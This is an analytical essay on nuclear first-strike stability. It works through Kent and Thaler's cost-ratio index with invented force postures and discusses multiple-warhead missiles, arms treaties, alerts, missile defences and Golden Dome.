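The two postures differ so much because an attacker has 1.5 warheads for each enemy silo in posture A and 15 in posture B. Better accuracy can't give the attacker in posture A a net gain, because even with a p of 1 it would destroy only one warhead for each one it used. When missiles carry m warheads each, the first shot at a silo destroys more warheads than it uses, on average, if m times p is more than 1. With p at 0.8, two warheads per missile are enough.

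The 500 warheads at sea limit what the attacker can achieve in either posture. Without them, the victim would have 200 warheads left in posture A and 40 in posture B. Fratricide on the scale described above would raise the victim's total in B from 540 to 620, which still leaves the attacker far ahead.

Canavan got a similar result by adding warheads to missiles on both sides at once. Each side has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones, the survivable ones carry two warheads each, and p is again 0.8. Each attacker divides its warheads between enemy missiles and other military targets to minimize its own costs. Increasing the load on each vulnerable missile from one warhead to three doubles each side's arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 2,000. Yet the retaliatory force shrinks slightly, because the attacker can now send far more warheads against silos, and fewer than 10 percent of the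 vulnerable missiles survive.

Arms cuts could make a first strike more attractive if, for example, a treaty removed submarines without keeping a larger share of the remaining ones at sea. Kent and colleagues therefore recommended combining any cuts with better basing. They also found, but decided not to emphasize, that some cheating on arms treaties could be stabilizing, since an opponent can't target secret weapons whose location it doesn't know.

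### The move towards single-warhead missiles

Early arms control encouraged posture B. The SALT talks of the 1970s focused on counting missiles, which was convenient because governments could count silos by satellite. Posture A has ten times as many missiles in silos as posture B, although both carry 1,000 warheads. A government that has reached a limit on missiles can still add warheads to each one.

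Kent tried to change how arms control agreements counted weapons. In 1983 Senator Sam Nunn proposed that each side scrap two old missiles or bombers for every new one. As Kent tells it in the RAND memoir, he pointed out that a country could comply by building bigger missiles, or avoid cuts by not modernizing at all. Kent and two colleagues instead proposed a ceiling on "standard weapon stations", a measure based on a missile's size or the number of warheads tested on it. A Soviet SS-18 would count as 20 stations and an American Minuteman II as 1.4, rather than each counting as one missile. President Reagan endorsed the plan, but Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks because of new American missiles in Europe, and as far as Kent knew, no treaty ever adopted the unit. The unit would have accounted for the SS-18's size, but a ceiling on total stations would not by itself have favoured posture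 A over posture B.

In April 1983, the Scowcroft Commission, which Reagan set up to decide where to base the new ten-warhead M-X missile, came closer to that distinction. It recommended developing a small single-warhead missile, later nicknamed Midgetman, because it would be a poor target. It also recommended putting 100 M-X missiles in existing silos. (Kent's memoir gives the figure as 50, the number the United States eventually deployed.) Kent thought the commission's paper a "masterpiece" of political justification, but objected that the M-X deployment concentrated more of the American force in a few targets. With p at 0.8, 100 attacking warheads would destroy 480 of the 500 warheads on those 50 missiles. The United States cancelled Midgetman in 1992 and kept the M-X until 2005.

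START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It allowed them on submarines, where they aren't fixed targets. Russia had more to give up because it depended heavily on large land-based missiles, and it would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States. Its parliament approved the treaty only in 2000, on condition that the United States stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002. Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it, and the ban never took effect.

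The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review then announced that the United States would unilaterally reduce every Minuteman III to one warhead, to lessen the incentive for either side to strike first. The Air Force finished removing the extra warheads in 2014 but kept the ability to put them back. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

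### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. The United States rejected the offer, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), but Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called for a "modernized" treaty instead, but *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) noted that nobody was negotiating one. When Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen in November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

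The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos across five states. The Air Force is prepared to give them more warheads if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, estimates that about half the missiles could carry three warheads, and that reloading 50 empty silos as well could bring the total to at most 800 warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025) puts the maximum at about 1,000.

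Loading more warheads onto submarines would be faster than loading them into silos, but it would still take many months. The Federation of American Scientists expects a realistic increase of 400 to 500 warheads, about half the theoretical maximum, because planners want to keep the option of a small strike, which a submarine can't make if all its missiles carry full loads. In February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had already started putting more missiles on some submarines. That would be surprisingly quick, since the Federation thought that reopening the launch tubes closed under New START would probably take several months, if not years.

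Russia never gave up land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, which can carry up to 1,092 warheads. About 40 are old SS-18s that can carry ten warheads each, so roughly an eighth of the missiles hold more than a third of the capacity. If Russia fully loaded the SS-18s, they would be very close to posture B. An attacker with a p of 0.8 could use 80 warheads and expect to destroy 384. Russia is replacing the SS-18 with the Sarmat, which will probably also carry up to ten warheads, and announced a successful test in May 2026. It is also replacing its 78 single-warhead Topol-M missiles with the Yars, which carries up to three.

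China's force is harder to classify. Since 2020 it has built or started building about 350 new silos, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 620 warheads. Some of its DF-5 missiles carry several warheads. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles in its three new silo fields, which have 320 silos between them. Suppose it has loaded 100, with one warhead on each, and an attacker cannot tell which silos are full. Hitting every silo twice would take 640 warheads and destroy 96 of the missiles. Empty silos can protect a force almost as well as additional submarines, provided that the attacker can't tell them from full ones. But they also alarm the other side, whose planners have to allow for China filling them, perhaps with missiles that carry several warheads.

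India first tested a missile with multiple warheads in March 2024. It tested another, an Agni-V, on 8 May 2026, sending several payloads to widely separated targets in the Indian Ocean region, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *India Confirms New Test of MIRV-Capable Agni-V Missile* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Indian Test-Launch of MIRV Missile Latest Sign Of Emerging Nuclear Arms Race* calls the spread of such missiles destabilizing. The Agni-V can launch from a truck, so an enemy can't just aim at a known silo. The stronger worry is which targets India could threaten with several accurate warheads per missile, and how its neighbours would respond.

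### The argument over adding warheads

Multiple warheads are cheap because they share a missile, a silo and a crew. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate of about $100 million in one-time costs to put more warheads on Minuteman, a small sum for a nuclear programme. It also argues that more warheads would hedge against better missile defences. Replacement missiles are years away, so the United States has few other quick ways to expand its deployed force. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, agrees that the administration would be right to add them.

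The main military argument in the CSIS paper is that the United States should be able to threaten Russian and Chinese nuclear forces at the same time. China's new silos greatly increase the number of warheads this would require. Assigning two warheads to each of 350 silos would take 700, and the whole Minuteman force now carries 400.

The stability case against uploading begins with American silos. At present Russia would have to use 800 warheads, two per silo, to destroy 384. That is more than two warheads used for each one destroyed, and almost half of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that Russia has deployed. If 200 of the American missiles carried three warheads each and Russia knew which ones, it could fire 200 warheads, one at each of those silos, and expect to destroy 480. Hundreds of American warheads would still be safe at sea, which limits how much this would weaken the American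 position.

The effect on Russia and China is probably more important. An American force large enough to attack both countries' silos would give their leaders more reason to fear a first strike. They could respond by adding warheads or by preparing to launch on warning. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told senators that Russia could "sprint ahead" in such a race, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Russia might not move that fast with its land-based missiles, since Kristensen and colleagues think changing the warheads on all of them could take several years.

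Much of this dispute reflects the conflict Kent acknowledged between limiting damage and first-strike stability. Putting the extra warheads on submarines instead of in silos would settle only part of the dispute. It would avoid creating more valuable targets on American soil, but accurate submarine warheads can also destroy silos, so Russian and Chinese planners would have to count them as a threat to their silos.

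## Turning survivors into costs and a single index

In posture B, a first strike leaves the attacker with 1,300 warheads and the victim with 540. Whether the strike was worth making depends on how much damage the remaining warheads could do, and 540 warheads might destroy a tenth of the attacker's country or nearly all of it. In 1988 Kent's team marked the danger zones on its graphs by judgement. Kent and Thaler's 1989 RAND report replaced judgement with a three-step calculation that converts warheads to damage, damage to cost, and costs to an index.

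### From warheads to damage

Kent used the term "value structure" for what a government would most hate to lose. For the Soviet Union, he listed the population, war-supporting industry, the forces it could send into neighbouring regions, and the national leadership. Damage is the percentage of this value that an attack destroys. The team drew a curve for each country relating damage to the number of weapons used against value, not counting weapons the attacker had already used on silos or bomber bases.

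Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, because an attacker hits the most valuable targets first and each further weapon destroys less. American value was also more concentrated than Soviet value. According to Kent's RAND memoir, 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, so the same number of surviving weapons would have done more harm to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

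The worked case needs a curve too. Let W be the number of warheads used against value, and let damage be

$$D = 1 - e^{-W/1000}$$

In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, Canavan (1997) uses the same form for countries with about 1,000 value targets each and calls it perhaps the simplest curve with diminishing returns. The first thousand warheads destroy 63 percent of a country's value, the second thousand another 23 percent and the third about 9 percent. At 2,000 warheads, 86 percent is destroyed, slightly more than Kent's figure for the United States.

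The shape of the curve strongly affects the incentive to strike first. If a first strike cuts the enemy's retaliation from 3,000 warheads to 2,000, it saves the attacker only 9 percent of its value. Cutting retaliation from 1,000 warheads to none saves 63 percent. Each enemy weapon destroyed therefore saves the attacker more when fewer are left, but the attacker may be unable to destroy the last ones if they are on submarines at sea.

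A single percentage adds together dead civilians, wrecked factories and a lost government, but leaders who cared mainly about staying in power would draw a different curve from leaders who cared mainly about the population. Canavan concedes that a more detailed version would need facts about preferences and priorities that are "not known or knowable".

### From damage to cost

A side's cost in Kent's method is the damage it suffers plus a smaller penalty for the damage it fails to inflict:

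$$C = D_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,(1 - D_{\text{enemy}})$$

The damage preference, λ, is the weight a government puts on harming the enemy relative to protecting itself. Kent assumed that each side would care more about its own losses and set λ at 0.3, though the method works with any value. At 0.3, leaving another 10 percent of the enemy's value intact is as bad as losing another 3 percent of one's own. If both sides lose 70 percent of their value in a war, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

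Costs range from zero, for a country that suffers no damage and destroys everything the enemy values, to 1.3, for a country that loses everything and inflicts no damage. Kent also assigned peace a cost of zero, but he regarded every real war as worse than peace.

That zero is set separately from the formula, which would give each side a cost of 0.3 in peacetime for leaving its enemy unharmed. Canavan's 2001 paper does apply the penalty to peace. In one of its examples, with a higher λ of 0.6, a side that was sure of going first would prefer war to peace once each vulnerable missile carried more than about three and a half warheads, even if it did not fear an attack. Kent's choice seems better for his purpose, since he wanted to study wars that start from fear. But it means that undamaged enemy cities count as a loss only once war begins.

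Canavan's 1997 paper identifies a more basic difficulty. The two kinds of damage fall on different countries and have no common unit, so adding them is not formally a sound basis for either side's decisions. The paper uses a weighted sum anyway because it is simple and confines the difficulty to one number, λ.

### From four costs to one index

To find each side's costs of going first (C1) and second (C2), an analyst follows the drawdown curve to the attack that the first striker would choose, reads off the weapons left on both sides, and applies the damage curve and the cost formula. Kent and Thaler then multiplied the two sides' ratios:

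$$I = \frac{C1_{\text{US}}}{C2_{\text{US}}} \times \frac{C1_{\text{Soviet}}}{C2_{\text{Soviet}}}$$

An index of 1 means that neither side can reduce its costs by striking first. The index would be 0 if either side could strike first at no cost, however little the other side could gain by striking first. Most cases fall between 0 and 1.

The index describes the pair of forces, so there are no separate American and Soviet indices. This is convenient but loses information about each side. An index of 0.36 could come from two ratios of 0.6, or from one of 0.9 and one of 0.4. The second pair is more lopsided, and a government would want to know which side had the stronger reason to attack. Each side's ratio is also its strike threshold when peace costs nothing.

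The index also does not measure how bad a war would be, because costs of 0.45 and 0.50 give the same ratio as costs of 0.90 and 1.00.

Kent used the index to rank postures, and analysts cannot convert it into a probability of war. The index depends on λ, the damage curves and what the analyst counts as value. If the analyst holds these fixed and changes only the forces, the difference between two results can still be informative.

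### Costs in the worked case

The figures below come from applying the method to the two invented countries, with λ at 0.3 and the damage curve above. Kent and Thaler did not calculate these figures. The attacker fires one warhead at each silo in posture A and two at each silo in posture B, then uses everything it has left against value. The victim retaliates against value with everything that survives.

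| | Posture A | Posture B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's warheads left for value | 500 | 1,300 |
| Victim's warheads left for value | 700 | 540 |
| Damage to attacker | 50% | 42% |
| Damage to victim | 39% | 73% |
| Cost of going first (C1) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Cost of going second (C2) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| C1/C2 for each side | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Stability index | 1.60 | 0.31 |

For posture B, the cost of going first is 0.417 for the attacker's own damage plus 0.3 × 0.273 for the enemy's surviving value, or 0.50 in total. The cost of going second is 0.727 plus 0.3 × 0.583, or 0.90. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.55 for both countries, so the index is 0.55 squared.

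In posture A, the attacker suffers more damage than the victim, so going first gains nothing. The index is above 1, although Kent described it as lying between 0 and 1. His upper limit holds when an attacker who can't limit damage breaks even, but here the attacker does worse. Canavan's 1997 paper also finds ratios above 1, for example when the kill probability is low. When both ratios are above 1, as they are here, neither side gains by going first, so a rise in the index from 1.6 to 2 would make little practical difference.

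In posture A, the victim's cost depends on what the attacker hits. An attacker that fired all 1,500 warheads at value targets and none at silos would face 1,500 in return, giving it a cost of 0.84. Hitting the silos would lower that to 0.69, so an attacker trying to keep its own cost low would hit them. But a government that still expected an all-out attack on its cities would also put its cost of going second at 0.84. Striking first, at 0.69, would then appear to have the lower cost, even in posture A.

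The attack assumed in posture B does not quite minimize the attacker's cost. Firing a third round of warheads at the silos would reduce that cost from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the round would destroy fewer warheads than it used. The formula gives more weight to preventing damage to oneself than to inflicting it, so an attacker may rationally use more warheads than it destroys. The index is 0.31 with or without the third round.

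Without the 500 submarine warheads at sea, posture B would be much less stable. The cost of going first would drop to 0.17 and the index to 0.04.

Even so, the country that strikes first in posture B loses 42 percent of everything it values. It is hard to imagine a government calling that a success. Davis argued that leaders should hear constantly that a first strike could not limit damage to a tolerable level. They might then see that the most important consequence of going second, the loss of national survival, would also follow from going first. He also doubted that leaders in a crisis would weigh the expected outcomes as calmly as an analyst does. They might attack because they feared the worst outcome of waiting and hoped for the best outcome of attacking.

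### What Kent's team found

In the models, American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable, although some people argued otherwise at the time. Even at its everyday level of alert, each side had enough survivable weapons that the other could not limit damage much by striking first. The 1988 study by Kent and colleagues put this cautiously, finding no "undue degree of first-strike instability". Kent and Thaler still judged stability to be robust in 1990, before either side had built nationwide missile defences.

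The team's warning that arms cuts could make a first strike more attractive applied to the proposals for START, the treaty the two governments were then negotiating. A ban on mobile land-based missiles would have had much the same effect as removing submarines.

In the worked case, a treaty's effect on the index depends heavily on which warheads it removes. Suppose each country in posture B gives up 250 warheads. The index falls from 0.31 to 0.17 if the warheads come from submarines at sea, but rises to 0.37 if they come from 25 of its ten-warhead silo missiles.

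Some calculations favour cuts. In a 1997 paper, Canavan modelled identical forces of vulnerable three-warhead missiles. With many missiles, the ratio of C1 to C2 was about half that for single-warhead missiles. When each side had only 100 missiles, the gap shrank to about 10 percent. This is partly because neither side can do much damage with so few warheads, so the cost formula's penalty for leaving the enemy unharmed makes up a large part of both costs and moves their ratio towards 1. In a 2001 paper that also included survivable missiles, Canavan warned that smaller forces were not necessarily more stable.

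Kent also found that larger arsenals need not reduce first-strike stability. He argued that extra weapons for attacking silos don't matter if each side always has a large force that the other can't target. This follows from the flat part of the damage curve. In the worked case, a country with 3,000 warheads safely at sea could destroy 95 percent of its attacker's value, whatever happened to its silos. The argument is much weaker for small arsenals, where each surviving warhead makes a larger difference. Kent thought the method could help with such cases, including India and Pakistan. He also accepted that an arms race would harm relations between the superpowers in ways the index left out.

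The finding that some cheating on treaties could be stabilizing follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose both countries in posture B hide 200 extra warheads in breach of a treaty. An attacker can use its own hidden warheads but can't find the enemy's, so each side's retaliatory force grows from 540 to 740 and the index rises from 0.31 to 0.41. The effect depends on each government knowing that the other has hidden weapons. Otherwise it would still expect retaliation from 540 warheads and would have no additional reason to hold back. The calculation also leaves out how a government would react on discovering that its rival had broken a treaty.

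### The dispute over alerts

In the team's calculations, putting forces on alert improved first-strike stability because it lowered a country's cost of going second and raised its enemy's cost of going first. Kent therefore recommended that American and Soviet leaders learn to see alerts early in a crisis as stabilizing.

Suppose that in posture B only half of the submarine warheads are normally at sea. The other 250 are in port, where an attacker can destroy them with a few warheads, while the attacker can still use all of its own warheads. The index is then 0.12. If one country sends its remaining submarines to sea, the index rises to 0.19, and if both do, it returns to 0.31.

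Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, saw alerts very differently. His *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* starts from the outbreak of the First World War, when European governments ordered their armies to mobilize. Each mobilization prompted others even though nothing had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the plans worked like ratchets that could move only towards war. Bracken feared that nuclear alerts would interact in the same way, because each side could detect the other's precautions almost at once through its warning systems and might mistake them for threats.

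In one of Bracken's examples, from April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft, partly to show Soviet commanders that it had noticed. The submarines soon went back to their usual patrol areas. Bracken points out that in a crisis, the same dispersal might have looked like preparation for an attack.

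His second concern is the strain on command systems. In 1979 an operator's mistake caused a false warning that the United States was under nuclear attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and missile and submarine bases went on higher alert. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a similar warning. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off, and the US Pacific commander's airborne command post left its base in Hawaii.

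The North American warning command safely handled about 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982. Bracken accepts that layers of checks make a single fault very unlikely to start a war in peacetime. But going on alert removes some of those checks just when commanders have more information to interpret and more military activity to explain. They may then mistake several unrelated events for parts of one attack.

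Something like this happened one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were in fact a flock of swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

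None of these incidents led to a nuclear attack, and none involved both superpowers at full nuclear alert. Bracken has to rely on the analogy with 1914 for that situation, and the analogy may exaggerate the danger, because a submarine at sea can wait, whereas a mobilized army needs to move. But the lack of a disaster under partial alerts is weak evidence about full ones.

Bracken and Kent are partly answering different questions. Bracken worries that at a high level of alert, leaders would stop choosing between war and peace and start choosing between striking first and striking second. Kent's calculation begins at that point and measures how much a government that seriously expects an attack would gain by striking first. It holds that expectation fixed while the forces change, whereas Bracken argues that an alert changes the expectation.

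Both effects can operate at once. In the example with submarines in port, an alert by one country raises the other's ratio of C1 to C2 from 0.35 to 0.52, so the other country would strike first only if it put the chance of an attack above 52 percent, rather than 35 percent. If its estimate rose from 20 percent before the alert to 40 percent after it, it would still prefer to wait, because the alert also raised the threshold. If its estimate rose to 60 percent, it would prefer to strike. The force calculation can supply the thresholds, but not how much the alert changes the country's estimate.

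The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review considered keeping fewer American missiles on alert and fewer submarines at sea. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, the review concluded that this could weaken crisis stability, because an adversary might attack before the forces had finished returning to alert. This supports Kent's view that vulnerable forces are dangerous in a crisis. It also points to a risk in his recommendation, since a country that begins an alert gives its enemy a reason to attack before the alert is complete.

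Some kinds of alert seem much safer than others. A submarine that leaves port is harder to destroy and lets its government wait longer before deciding. A bomber with its engines running is also harder to destroy, but it depends on timely warning and looks the same whether its crew expects to escape an attack or carry one out. Kent reports in his memoir that some officials, including the head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, accepted "in principle" that sending submarines out and readying bombers should count as stabilizing. As far as Kent knew, nobody really put the idea into practice.

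Forces that can survive without an alert, which Kent preferred, would avoid the problem. In the worked case, this means keeping all 500 submarine warheads at sea in peacetime. The index is then 0.31 before the crisis starts, and neither country has to make a sudden move that the other might misread.

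## Testing the index against its assumptions

Posture B's index of 0.31 depends on several guesses. The worked case assumes that a warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it targets, that 500 warheads are safe at sea, that λ is 0.3, and that each country has about 1,000 targets worth destroying. The table shows how changing each assumption alone affects the index.

| Change to posture B | C1 | C2 | Index |
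|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| p of 0.5, still two warheads per silo | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| p of 0.5, five warheads per silo | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| p of 1, one warhead per silo | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 200 warheads at sea | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| λ of 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| 500 value targets in each country | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0.44 |

With p at 0.5, two warheads per silo leave 25 of the 100 silos intact instead of 4, and the index rises to 0.49. But an attacker with less accurate missiles would fire five warheads at each silo, because that minimizes its own cost, and the index would then be only 0.42. More than a third of the apparent gain in stability came from assuming that the attacker wouldn't adjust.

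Even perfect accuracy lowers the index only to 0.25. The sea force matters more, because it supplies 500 of the 540 warheads that retaliate. If only 200 warheads are at sea, the index falls to 0.14. An error of that size is plausible, since American agencies badly misjudged Soviet missile numbers around 1960. An analyst with limited time should probably use it to check the estimate of warheads at sea.

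Doubling λ barely changes the index. In posture B, the attacker suffers 57 percent as much damage as the victim and leaves 47 percent as much enemy value intact as the victim does. C1/C2 always lies between those two percentages, and λ only determines where.

Posture A's index stays at 1 or above under all of these changes to p, the sea force, λ and the number of targets. So the conclusion that A is more stable than B doesn't depend on the guesses, though the size of the gap does.

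### When peace has a cost

λ matters much more if peace costs each side λ, as the formula implies, instead of the zero that Kent assumed. With λ at 0.3, Ellsberg's formula then puts posture B's strike threshold at (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 33 percent, instead of 55 percent. A government that did not fear an attack would still have no reason to start a war, since 0.50 is more than 0.30.

But if each country has only 100 warheads at sea, C1 drops to about 0.25. If the cost of peace is set at zero, a government would strike only if it put the chance of being attacked above 30 percent. If the cost of peace is set at 0.30, it would gain by striking even if it were certain the other side would never attack.

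Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the crossover from about 165 warheads at sea to about 550. Even with its full 500 at sea, posture B is then below the crossover, with a C1 of 0.58 against a cost of peace of 0.60. The same change in λ lowered the index only from 0.31 to 0.29, so an analyst who looked only at the index would miss the shift in the crossover.

Canavan, whose 2001 paper does give peace this cost, proposes replacing the ratio C1/C2 with C1 minus the cost of inaction. This difference is negative when a side has an incentive to strike. Canavan argues that nobody plans to strike second, so a government cannot base a decision on C2. The paper divides every cost by 1 + λ, which makes the cost of inaction λ/(1 + λ), or 0.38 when λ is 0.6, but does not change C1/C2.

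That leaves out the fear Kent set out to measure. A government may strike even though it would be better off at peace, because it expects to suffer C2 if it waits. Some sides in Canavan's own examples strike for this reason.

The paper reintroduces C2 through a game in which each government decides whether to enter a confrontation before chance determines which of them can strike first. With five warheads on each vulnerable missile, C1 is 0.33 and C2 is 0.74. A side certain of going first would prefer war to inaction, which has a cost of 0.38. A side with an even chance of going first expects a cost of about 0.54 from entering, so it stays out. Both sides stay out as long as neither has more than an 88 percent chance of going first. This safety depends on each side believing that the other might well strike first, and it would disappear if one side discovered during a crisis that it had the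 chance to do so.

The dispute is partly about whether starting a nuclear war could ever be better than leaving an enemy unharmed. The political scientist Robert Powell, whom Canavan quotes, assumed that a state would rather submit to its adversary than fight a general nuclear war, even if it were sure of striking first. Canavan replies that this may hold for wars of extinction but not for strikes on missiles, airfields and ports.

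A later calculation, in Canavan's *Variation of Strike Incentives with Damage Preferences*, is closer to Powell's position. It adds about 100 high-value targets, such as cities, to each country and assumes that each side cares twice as much about saving its own as about destroying the enemy's. Each side has 2,000 weapons, half of them survivable. About 400 retaliatory warheads fall on the attacker's high-value targets, enough to destroy nearly all of them. As λ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the cost of inaction rises from 1.1 to 1.9, but C1 is never below 2.5, so striking is always much worse.

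This seems closer to how nuclear governments have behaved. The earlier preference for war arose because the formula counted an unharmed enemy as a serious loss but left out the attacker's cities. An analyst who finds C1 below λ should doubt the formula before concluding that the government prefers war. Reporting C1 and C2 next to the index would at least let readers notice such cases.

### Missile defences

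The index can also be high when one country could attack another without being harmed. Suppose one country in posture B acquires a defence that stops every missile and the other has none. The defended country could destroy 78 percent of what the other values and lose nothing, whoever started the war. Going first makes no difference to either side, so both ratios are 1 and the index is 1. Yet if the cost of peace is 0.30, the defended country would gain a great deal by attacking, because its cost of war is only 0.07.

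Kent's RAND memoir describes the same effect in calculations for the forces of about 1989. The index was high when only one superpower had strong defences and when both did, but it was lower in the cases between those two.

Kent and Randall DeValk had explored that middle ground in 1986. They described a defence only by the number of ballistic missile warheads it could stop. In one hypothetical case, the United States has 5,000 missile warheads, 2,000 of them in silos, and the Soviet Union has 7,000, with 6,000 in silos. The Soviet Union also has many more warheads suited to attacking silos, and each is more likely to destroy a silo than its American counterpart. Each side's defence can stop 3,800 warheads.

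| | United States strikes first | Soviet Union strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at silos | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Warheads that get through | 0 | 1,200 |
| Victim's silo warheads left | 6,000 | 800 |
| Victim's submarine warheads | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Retaliation launched | 7,000 | 3,800 |
| Retaliation that gets through | 3,200 | 0 |

This is conditional survival for the Soviet Union, which can stop every American missile only if it strikes first. The United States cannot protect itself whether or not it strikes first. The figure of 800 surviving American warheads seems high, since 1,200 Soviet warheads with the stated kill probability of 0.7 should leave only about 500, but a lower figure would make the Soviet position even stronger. "Assured survival", which does not depend on striking first, would require a defence that could stop the enemy's whole force. The United States would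 have to stop 7,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 5,000.

Kent and Thaler computed the index across the full range of defences and found what Kent calls a "sinkhole" where the American defence could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet defence about 2,000 to 5,000. Bombers made some difference, because missile defences don't stop them. The Soviet Union had few bombers and kept few on alert, so its bombers could not make up for the missiles that failed to get through.

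The worked case also has a sinkhole, a range of defence levels at which the index drops close to zero. Suppose each country in posture B can stop a fixed number of warheads in any attack, but two of the attacker's warheads still reach each silo. The index falls from 0.31 to 0.25 with defences that stop 100 warheads, and to 0.14 with defences that stop 300. Defences that stop 540 can block the entire retaliation, and the index falls to 0.03. It returns to 1 if each side can stop all 1,500. If only one country has the 540-warhead defence, the index is 0.06. That country has the stronger incentive to strike first, since its ratio is 0.12 and the other's is 0.54.

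Kent and DeValk thought that two countries could cross this region safely if both kept their offensive and defensive forces hard to destroy. With the forces of the 1980s, the United States would also have had to build defences at nearly twice the Soviet rate. When Kent once took an official of the Strategic Defense Initiative through the analysis, the official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the lowest point of the sinkhole on the chart.

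### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage is supposed to protect only against small nuclear states and surprise strikes on national leaders by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

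Russia and China object mainly to the combination of these defences with American strike weapons. In a joint statement quoted in CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, they describe a first strike followed by defences that repel a "radically weakened retaliatory strike", which is conditional survival in other words. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) reports that Russia had earlier sought, but did not get, legally binding guarantees that American defences would not be aimed at its strategic forces.

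The planned system may not come close to this. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a defence broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while the general in charge says his programme will cost $185 billion over ten years. The 7,800 orbital interceptors in CBO's version could engage only ten targets at a time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes CBO's warning that a full-scale attack by a peer or near-peer could overwhelm the system.

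A space-based defense needs many interceptors for each missile because the interceptors orbit the Earth. Wright (2026) explains in *Space-based Missile Defense* that an interceptor in low orbit soon passes out of range of any given launch site, so another must always be arriving to replace it. Each interceptor also has very little time to act, since American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn out about three minutes after launch. An attacker could launch many missiles together from one area, or first use cheap ground-based weapons to open a gap in the constellation. A country that expects war therefore has a reason to destroy the satellites early, which adds a separate first-move advantage.

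In the worked case, mutual defences that stop ten warheads would lower the index only from 0.31 to 0.30. If they stopped ten missiles carrying ten warheads each, it would fall to 0.25. These effects are small because the retaliation would involve so many warheads. A government that expected only 30 warheads to survive a first strike would have much more reason to worry about the same defence. Analysts should therefore compare a defence with the retaliation it would face. China's retaliation could be far smaller than its total arsenal.

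Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that a missile defence can be ineffective and still dangerous, because rivals respond to what it might become. They expect Russia and China to add warheads and build weapons that evade or attack the system. They also argue that trying to hit missiles during launch would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) also warns of an arms race without the promised protection. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, however, says it is hard to imagine Russia or China launching a massive first strike because the United States had decided to build the system, though they might develop weapons to counter it.

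These views are compatible. A decision to build does not immediately change either side's C1 or C2, but the weapons both sides add over the next decade could. Kent and Thaler accepted in 1990 that a defence against accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and third countries might be small enough to leave first-strike stability intact, although they judged that the first phase of the Reagan-era plan was too large. Golden Dome's 2028 stage probably falls within their exception, but a system that actually met the president's order would not.

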